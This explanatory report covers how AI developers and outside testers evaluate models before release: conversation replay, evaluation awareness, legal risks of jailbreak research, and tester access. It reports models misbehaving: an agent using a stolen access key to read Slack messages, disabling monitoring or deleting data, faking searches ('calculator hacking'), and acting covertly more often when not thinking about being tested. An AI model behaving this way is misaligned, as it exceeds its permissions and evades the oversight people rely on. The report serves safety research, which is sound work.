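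| Failures per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers can reduce. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

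The GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every failure would stay as common as in GPT-5.2. Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed substantially, but a company cannot know in advance which failures those will be. The researchers also revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected mistakes in the comparison figures. The study is good evidence that replay gives a useful warning, but much weaker evidence that a company can rely on any single forecast.

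Replay can also reveal kinds of failure nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automatic search of replayed conversations would have found it before release. But the researchers ran that search afterwards, and calculator hacking was the only new failure of its kind in the period, so the result is weak evidence of how many others such a search would miss. Replay might have caught GPT-4o's flattery in individual answers, but it would have missed any harm that built up over weeks of use because it generates only one new answer per conversation.

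### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder when a model takes actions as well as producing text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate those systems' responses. They gave it the results from the original task, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. They then showed a judge model a real record and an imitation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

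OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The monitor flagged no action by either model as part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI considers these results more useful for predicting behavior inside the company than among customers, who use the model differently.

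### How rare a failure can a company rule out?

If a company sees no failures in *n* independent conversations, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, by the earlier calculation for rare harms. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, the company therefore needs about three million conversations, all correctly judged to be free of that failure.

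If the detector misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*, so the company needs six million conversations. A larger sample doesn't help with a kind of failure that the detector never recognizes.

If the detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms in three million conversations. Someone has to check them before the company can say that the true count is zero.

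The conversations must also be independent. Three million conversations might come from 100,000 people with 30 each. If the failure affects either all of a person's conversations or none, the company effectively has only 100,000 observations and can rule out only a failure rate above 3 in 100,000 people.

The monitor found no harmful plans in Astra's 54,218 tasks. By this rule, the true rate is at most about one in 18,000 tasks, or one in 9,000 if the monitor missed half of such plans. Employees could quickly run more than 18,000 tasks, so a serious failure could still occur soon after release.

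Finding a new type of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to find any type that occurred in more than one in 35,000 conversations. If the search detected only half of the cases, the limit would be about one in 17,500.

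The paper's example of a danger the method can't reliably detect is a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. A service with a million conversations a day would have such a catastrophe every ten days on average.

A company can improve its chances of finding failures by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the biased selection. OpenAI's LASER tool chooses conversations that are especially useful for safety tests. This approach helps only if the company can guess where failures occur. If the danger comes from something earlier models couldn't do, old conversations may not contain the relevant situation.

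### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Some models can distinguish tests from live use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only during tests would look safe until its release. Real conversations lack the usual signs of a test, so a model should be less likely to behave well in them just because it has detected one.

Williams and colleagues checked this by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The model seemed to rely mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

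A model may be able to recognize a test when asked without thinking about being tested during the test itself. Researchers look for such thoughts by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. GPT-5.2 made such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, and in about 0.02% of real conversations.

Newer models often voice this suspicion. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

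Even with realistic replay, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced the original records, so some of that last gap may come from differences between models rather than from the replay. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which a judge mistook Astra's replay for the real record 42.6% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but some differences remain detectable, and Astra might notice others that the judge missed.

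When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's better record therefore doesn't seem to depend on suspicions it wrote down. It could still depend on unwritten ones, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it is unaware of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam voiced awareness of being tested about as often in most of one set of safety tests as in ordinary use. The report cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

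Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied simple statistical detectors to the internal signals of six models with published weights. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the detectors picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it may be a difference in style and may not affect what the models do. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal signals also largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

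Researchers can also easily overestimate how well a model recognizes tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability with 746 transcripts. Its tests are mostly chats, while its real records include a larger share of coding sessions. A judge could therefore be right about 62% of the time just by calling every chat a test and every coding session real. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring chats and coding sessions separately.

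Realistic traffic is also limited because it rarely includes the most dangerous tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes work for which people probably don't yet use models. A model put in charge of a power grid therefore has good evidence that it is being tested, however convincing the details are. As a result, replay reduces test awareness less for the dangers that most worry evaluators than for everyday misbehavior.

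### Whose conversations may a company use?

A company that stores a conversation might still not be allowed to test a new model on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a lawful basis for every use of personal data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The company must also state its purposes when it collects the data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. British law is similar.

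When a customer asks a chatbot about a rash, testing next year's model on the message serves a further purpose beyond answering the question. The company is in a much stronger position if it told customers about such tests beforehand and let them refuse. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can sometimes justify developing an AI model, depending on whether the data is necessary and what people reasonably expect. Customers also mention health details and political opinions in ordinary chats, and using these requires an additional justification, such as explicit consent.

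Deleting names from messages does not necessarily exempt them from the GDPR, which stops applying only when nobody could reasonably identify the person. A message that mentions a job, a small town and a rare illness may still identify its writer.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts are therefore most reliable for the kinds of conversations they included. Suppose a company can use 60% of its conversations, and these contain 10 failures per 100,000 while the rest contain 50 per 100,000. The company would estimate a rate of 10 per 100,000 when the true rate was 26.

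Business use can be the largest gap in what a company learns from its live model. Some business customers' contracts require the developer to delete each message as soon as the model has answered it, which leaves no messages to replay through a new model. Silent parallel running might still be possible if the customer agreed. The new model would answer each message at the same time as the current one, software would grade the new model's answer, and the company would keep only a running count of failures. But nobody could later check whether the software had graded correctly, and an unfamiliar kind of failure would not appear in the count.

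Reporting only totals has a similar drawback, because outsiders cannot check the company's judgments against the conversations. It does protect customers, as long as the groups are large enough that no one can be identified from a single case.

Public collections of chats give outsiders a partial substitute for a company's private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older versions of ChatGPT. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. That is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and many are very short. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure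 most closely connected with agents and tools than for the others. Outsiders can use public chats to estimate how often a model gives harassing answers, but not how often an agent will lie about having finished its work.

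## May outsiders test a deployed model without permission?

An outsider who cannot see a company's stored conversations can still open a customer account and question its chatbot directly. But the contract that customers accept usually forbids the questions a safety researcher most wants to ask.

Suppose a researcher at an American university pays for an ordinary account to test whether a public chatbot will explain how to make explosives at home. If the chatbot gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, she needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Many of her messages will be jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, for example by hiding the request in a role-play.

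### Losing the account

An outside researcher who jailbreaks a deployed model even once probably breaches the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the methods researchers had used to find flaws.

A lawsuit over the breach is unlikely, because the company would have to show that a few thousand messages had harmed it, and the case would publicize her findings. But companies do sometimes sue their critics, who have to pay lawyers even if they win. In 2023 the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had studied hate speech on the site, partly for breaching its terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech,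 and X appealed.

The tester is much more likely to lose her account. If the company suspends her after 200 suspicious messages, she will need 15 accounts to finish the test. If she stops at the first suspension, she has a 98% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 50 attempts, but only an 18% chance of finding one that occurs once in 1,000.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe what happened to Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper, who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. Midjourney banned him, then banned the two new accounts he opened to finish the project, and did not refund his subscriptions.

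The researcher could avoid suspension by running a model with published weights on her own computer. Longpre and colleagues say this is why researchers often choose Meta's Llama models. But she would not learn how a commercial chatbot behaves with its filters and other safeguards switched on.

### Is a jailbreak a copyright violation?

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Parts of a chatbot's software are probably under copyright, so researchers feared that a company could sue them for bypassing its safeguards. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation. If a researcher sent 3,000 messages and each counted as a violation, she would owe at least $600,000, so even an unlikely claim could deter her.

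Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Security researchers already have an exemption. In the round that ended in 2024, supporters of AI research requested one for studying bias and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department supported legal protection for this work, as did the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult. Organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the request, partly because they thought it could increase piracy.

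The Copyright Office recommended refusal because it thought section 1201 did not apply to the research in the first place. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered the methods that researchers had described:

| What the researcher does | Does section 1201 apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account after a ban | No | She logs in with valid details |
| Waits between messages to stay within a usage limit | No | She is complying with the limit |
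| Changes her internet address to avoid a limit | Probably not | The limit does not effectively control access to a work |
| Writes a jailbreak | Probably not | The system appears to process it like any other message |
| Retrains a model so that its safeguards weaken | Probably not | Harmless retraining can weaken them too |
| Hacks the login system | It could | A login system does control access |

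The Librarian accepted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the refusal was not a statement about the underlying policy. The Office thought that if the research did involve copyrighted material, all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Office suggested the issue might be better suited to legislators or another agency.

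The refusal therefore helps the researcher, though less than an exemption would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that anyone threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over these common methods can now cite the Office's reasoning. But a court could disagree with the Office, which called parts of the evidence thin. The Office considered only online services, not AI built into phones or other devices. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

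The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets a deadline of December 7, 2026, for supporters of new exemptions to submit evidence. The next round of decisions is due in October 2027, so any new exemption for AI research would be at least ten months away.

### Is it hacking?

After the *Van Buren* ruling, a jailbreak sent from a valid account is weak grounds for a hacking claim under the CFAA. A ban strengthens the claim. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a company violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Opening another account after a ban may be the researcher's riskiest step, even though the Copyright Office does not consider it a violation of section 1201. The chatbot's developer would still usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 to sue the researcher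 under the CFAA.

Criminal charges are even less likely. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy, which Longpre and colleagues quote, covers people who access a computer only to find, study or fix a security weakness. They must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

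This definition fits the discovery that strangers can read customers' chats. It arguably covers a jailbreak that produces bomb instructions, since the jailbreak defeats a safeguard. It fits badly when a researcher finds that a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women or writes convincing propaganda on request, because nobody has broken into anything and the software may be working as built.

Another part of the policy gives bias researchers some help. It says that violating a website's terms, or creating fictional accounts on a hiring site, is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

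Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a legal defense for security researchers. If that defense covered only people looking for security vulnerabilities, it would have the same gap as the American policy. Britain also plans a defense for people authorized to test models for illegal sexual material, but it would not help someone testing for bias.

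Whether the researcher may keep the chatbot's answers depends on what they contain. In the United States she can usually possess instructions for making explosives, but in Britain she might need to show a reasonable excuse for having them.

### Are researchers really deterred?

Longpre and colleagues found signs of deterrence in informal discussions with other researchers. Some feared that losing an account would also end their other work. Others chose milder tests, such as studying text rather than more provocative images, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. The discussions are weak evidence of how common deterrence is, because the researchers all worked in the field and many wanted change. The discussions also left out people who had been deterred from safety research altogether, so they could have understated the problem.

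In March 2024 the same group organized an open letter calling for legal protection, and more than 350 people signed it. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024), an industry group and a group of academics, told the Copyright Office that the number of signatures showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures are evidence of concern, but they don't show that any signer abandoned a study.

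The Copyright Office looked for concrete examples and found few. In one study, researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main tests, partly because repeated failed jailbreak attempts led to suspension and partly because Ernie was designed for Chinese. They tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. The Office found no case in which fear of section 1201 had stopped a study.

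This evidence suggests that account suspensions interfere with some research, and that the possibility of a lawsuit deters people more than actual lawsuits do. A better study would ask a broad sample of researchers, including people who had never tested a chatbot, which projects they had dropped and why.

### What companies promise

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer two safe harbors to people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue them and treats their access as authorized. In a technical safe harbor, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to suspend or restrict their accounts. A researcher would need both, because a company that has promised not to sue her could still end her test by closing her account. Neither promise would protect her from criminal charges.

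The 2024 paper compared the policies of seven developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. None fully protected outside testers. Most promises covered only conventional security flaws, such as a way into another person's account. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a tester had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. The paper found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

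*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) republishes the comparison with the same seven systems, so it is not independent confirmation. It also describes some improvements. OpenAI had extended its protection to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the original paper. Anthropic had begun paying for jailbreaks that worked broadly in dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its model if testers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise.

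Some later policies remain narrow. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing but defines it as a search for security flaws, so a study of bias would not qualify.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a broader set of standard terms in January. The company runs bug bounty programs, in which businesses pay outsiders to report flaws, so it has a commercial interest in more testing. A business that adopts HackerOne's AI terms promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, grants limited exemptions from its own terms of service, and supports a researcher if someone else brings a claim. The business may not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively.

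These terms would give the researcher most of the protection of a legal safe harbor, but only if the chatbot's developer adopts them. HackerOne turns on its older protection for security research by default in new programs, but each business must opt in to the AI version. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI terms. The terms also cover only systems that the business owns or controls, so a bank that adopts them for a chatbot running on another company's model cannot promise that the model's developer won't sue.

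The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers some testers protection. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who receive access under the code and follow its conditions. The code does not clearly cover someone who opens an ordinary account without applying for access.

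### The attacker's identical message

Developers have a good reason to hesitate before protecting everyone who claims to be doing research, because attackers would make the same claim. A researcher and a would-be bomber may send identical requests, and the company sees only the message and some account details.

This objection is much stronger against a technical safe harbor than against a legal one. A company can decide whether to sue months later, once it has seen what the person did with the answer. Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules, so an attacker who later used the instructions could not rely on the promise not to sue. Breach-of-contract suits are also unlikely to catch many bombers, so companies would lose little by giving up the threat of suing.

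A company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the user is still sending messages. If it waits until the facts are clear, an attacker may already have the instructions he wanted. Mistakenly suspending a real researcher wastes her time and money, which is usually a smaller harm. A company can therefore reasonably suspend suspicious accounts quickly, as long as researchers have a way to get theirs back.

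### Registration, vetting and appeals

One proposed remedy is for researchers to register a test with the company before it begins. The researcher would submit her questions, dates and account details so that the company could recognize her messages. But the company could then refuse an embarrassing study, or make the chatbot more cautious on her account. She could avoid this by depositing the plan with her university instead. If the company suspended her account, the university could show that she had described the test in advance. An attacker could copy the wording of such a plan but would have trouble getting a university to confirm its date and author.

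Under independent vetting, someone other than the developer would approve researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving this role to universities, non-profits or the National AI Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers. Each organization would get its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to the organization responsible. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social-media data.

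How well vetting works depends heavily on who applies. Suppose 10,000 people try to get a chatbot to explain explosives, and 100 are researchers. A reviewer approves 95% of the researchers and mistakenly approves 2% of the others. If everyone applied, the reviewer would approve 95 researchers and 198 other people. If having to give a real name and employer discouraged 99% of the others from applying, the reviewer would approve only about two non-researchers. Checking identity could therefore help more than slightly improving the reviewer's judgment of proposals.

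The same requirement could exclude useful testers. Southen was an independent artist, and a university would not necessarily have vouched for him. Organizations held responsible for misuse may also approve only cautious projects, and a developer that chooses its partners can leave out its critics.

An appeal after suspension is open to people without an institution and takes less work than reviewing everyone beforehand. To be useful, it needs published criteria, a deadline and a reviewer outside the team that closed the account. Having an appeals process is not enough. Midjourney was one of the three companies where the survey found one, yet Southen lost his accounts there without warning or explanation. Appeals also need to be quick, because the company may have replaced the model by the time a researcher regains access.

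### When to publish

Safe harbors usually require researchers to follow disclosure rules. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and waits, often for 90 days, so the company can fix it before criminals learn about it. Longpre and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, under which researchers would also avoid other customers' data and stop testing if they came across it.

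The waiting period suits some AI flaws better than others. A company can sometimes block one jailbreak quickly, but a slightly reworded version may still work, and the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's chatbot. The researcher should therefore warn every developer she knows to be affected. If she finds that a chatbot treats women unfairly, secrecy protects the company's reputation more than the public, because there is no dangerous method for criminals to copy.

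A company can also use disclosure rules to keep unfavorable findings from the public. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across a set of biology questions, but required accepted applicants to sign nondisclosure agreements. The European code allows developers to delay publication, normally by no more than 30 business days, and longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would seriously increase the danger. The researcher could publish how often the chatbot explained explosives and keep the successful messages private, but other researchers would then need her cooperation, or the developer's, to check the result. Several studies in the Copyright Office's record took this approach, publishing only a few shortened examples.

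## What access can developers give external testers?

A developer can give invited testers a version of its chatbot without the safeguards that a researcher with an ordinary account has to work around. It can also share documents, answer questions and let testers work in its office. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives reasons for inviting outsiders, including checking the company's safety claims and guarding against blind spots.

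Developers usually give external testers structured access. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed it in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model's weights. People would use the model through an interface that the developer controls, so they could not copy the model or remove its restrictions. This keeps dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also prevents much of the research that outside scientists could do if they had the weights.

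In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) used interviews and a review of earlier studies to examine what access outside researchers need. They found that lack of access often limited research and that needs varied greatly by subject. Someone counting offensive answers may only need to ask the model many questions, while someone studying how it stores a fact has to look inside it. Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API", a connection to the model designed for researchers.

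In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe such arrangements along three dimensions: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More access in one dimension rarely makes up for too little in another. A thousand pages of documents are of little use to someone with three days to read them. A tester who sees only a model's answers will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), even with the full training data.

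### What a tester can conclude at each level

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1: black-box | Level 2: grey-box | Level 3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, earlier versions, a safeguards-off model | Fine-tuning, and the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Full view of the model's internal signals, with the ability to change them |
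| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the safeguards perform | How the company ran its own tests, and the model's tools and settings | Details of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

At level 1, a tester can establish that a danger exists. If the model answers a dangerous question correctly and completely with its safeguards off, that is cause for concern even without access to its internal signals. Ruling out a danger is much harder, because a better-worded question might have revealed it. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits minor updates and models that pose little risk.

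Level 2 makes a negative result more convincing because fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. A model that still fails after a skilled team has fine-tuned it probably lacks the ability, although another team might have chosen better examples.

Testers save time if they can see the model's word probabilities. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who asks it 100 times will usually get an estimate between about 21% and 39%, but one who can see the probabilities can read off the 30% directly. This works less well when the model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of each answer then depends on the reasoning the model has just written.

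At level 3, a tester can look for signs that a model is concealing an ability and can compare the company's published claims with its own transcripts. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Methods for interpreting internal signals are immature, so failing to find a hidden goal would be far from proof that none exists.

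Charnock and colleagues' scheme describes what companies had made public by January, though some may have offered more in private. The researchers think level 2 was already "clearly within reach". Level 1 is fairly demanding because it requires 20 working days, which few testers are known to have had.

### Two biology testers

Suppose an external tester gives the public version of a new model 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. It refuses 150 and answers the other 50, getting 35 right. She can report that the public version gave correct help on 17.5% of the questions as she worded them, but she can't tell how many it could answer correctly if it didn't refuse. That share could be anywhere from 17.5%, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to 92.5%, if it would have got them all right.

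The second tester has a model with its safeguards turned off, permission to fine-tune it, the developer's documents and six weeks. The model answers all 200 questions and gets 130 right, for an estimated accuracy of 65%, give or take about seven points. He then fine-tunes it on ordinary laboratory manuals and the score rises to 75%, so 65% was not the limit of the model's ability.

He learns from the documents that the developer removed papers on two families of viruses from the training data, and most of the model's remaining mistakes concern those viruses. He can check whether the precaution works by giving the model the missing papers and repeating his questions. The first tester would have seen only a few more wrong answers, and wouldn't have known that anyone who got the papers from a library might be able to correct them.

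The company needs results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests with safeguards show how much harmful information the model still gives out while they are working, and tests without them show what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. Neither test shows whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

### Why testers ask to see inside the model

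The case for white-box access is strongest when testers want to know how a model is inclined to behave. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation institute AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness makes a model's inclinations hard to learn from its answers alone.

Apollo's main evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on the model o3. OpenAI let the researchers edit the model's written reasoning and measure how often it then acted covertly. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Without this access, the researchers could not have shown that the model behaved worse when it wasn't thinking about a test.

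Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal signals for unspoken suspicion. It found signs of this at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken suspicion. When Anthropic suppressed the signals connected with the unspoken suspicion, some kinds of misbehavior increased.

Apollo concludes that testers should by default see a model's internal signals wherever they have reason to suspect that it recognizes tests or is deliberately underperforming. It also wants outside testers to get an equivalent of any technique that a company's own staff relied on. This second rule is good because nobody has to predict which techniques will matter in two years. But it would also reward companies for not developing such techniques, since they would then have nothing to share.

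Apollo earns its money by evaluating models, so it has an interest in the outcome. The Mythos Preview results are Anthropic's own, so they show that the techniques find something, but not that outsiders would find more. Test awareness had only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5. For the biology testers, fine-tuning and a model with its safeguards off would probably matter more than access to internal signals. But a tester asking whether a model would deceive its developer now needs more than the model's answers.

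### How long testers have had

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published figures on how long external testers had with new models. Most come from system cards, the reports developers publish alongside their models. An AI model collected the figures and miclchen spot-checked them, so any single figure could be wrong.

| Model | Tester | Time | Where published |
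|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | System card |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |

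METR said its work on o3 took three weeks, which matches the system card if OpenAI counted only working days. GPT-5 had the longest documented access period among recent models. METR received a first version on July 10, 20 working days before OpenAI released the model on August 7, and spent about three weeks of that time testing.

These figures can't show a trend, because many companies don't disclose how long testers had, but they do show that a week or so has been common. Such short access can prevent a formal assessment. Twelve days before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Apollo received a first version, and it received a second two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

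Giving testers more time can delay a release or leave them testing an outdated model. To allow 20 working days without postponing the release, a company has to hand over the model a month early, and the model may change a good deal before then. OpenAI dealt with this for o3 by giving testers both early versions and the final candidates, according to its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). Testers can then design their experiments on an early version and repeat the important ones on a final candidate.

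### What a developer risks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined the dangers of letting testers in. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research institute, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project. Its central product is a matrix that rates each kind of access against each kind of security risk. Part of it looks like this:

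| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real harm | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium | Low |
| Read internal signals and weights | High | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the model | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
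| See test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | Low | High |

A rating of "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is. Even letting testers ask a model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because someone can train a copy on the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model the most dangerous kind of access, because a tester, or someone who stole the tester's password, could insert a backdoor. A developer could avoid much of that danger by giving the tester a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

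The ratings are expert judgments, and most of the incidents cited to support them did not involve evaluators. The closest is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the whole model, including its weights, appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had sent researchers the weights themselves, which structured access is designed to avoid, so the case supports structured access more than it counts against it.

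The matrix also has no separate row for a model with its safeguards turned off, although that may be the most dangerous access a tester can get without the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyberattack. Someone who stole the evaluator's password could do the same, so the developer has to worry about the tester's security as well as their honesty.

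Most safeguards for external access are familiar from other industries. Developers can screen testers, require a physical security key at login, give each person only the access their task requires, and record every session. Accounts should expire automatically, because a forgotten one can let an intruder in long after the test has ended. Contracts can require testers to destroy data and promptly report any dangerous ability they discover in the system.

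### Hiding the model from the tester, and the test from the developer

The simplest protection against theft is to have testers work in a room at the company, on its computers, and take nothing away without approval. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site testing "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". By the end of 2026, OpenAI was supplying outside evaluators with devices and temporary workspace.

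When a test runs on the developer's computers, the developer can see it. The developer could train its next model on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless, or fix the model's behavior only on the examples it had seen. If the questions are dangerous or secret, the tester may not be allowed to show them to the company. Recording every session to detect theft makes this worse, because the logs also contain the test.

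A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read what is inside. A test might run as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and compute a score.
2. The chip issues a signed statement of exactly which program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
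3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

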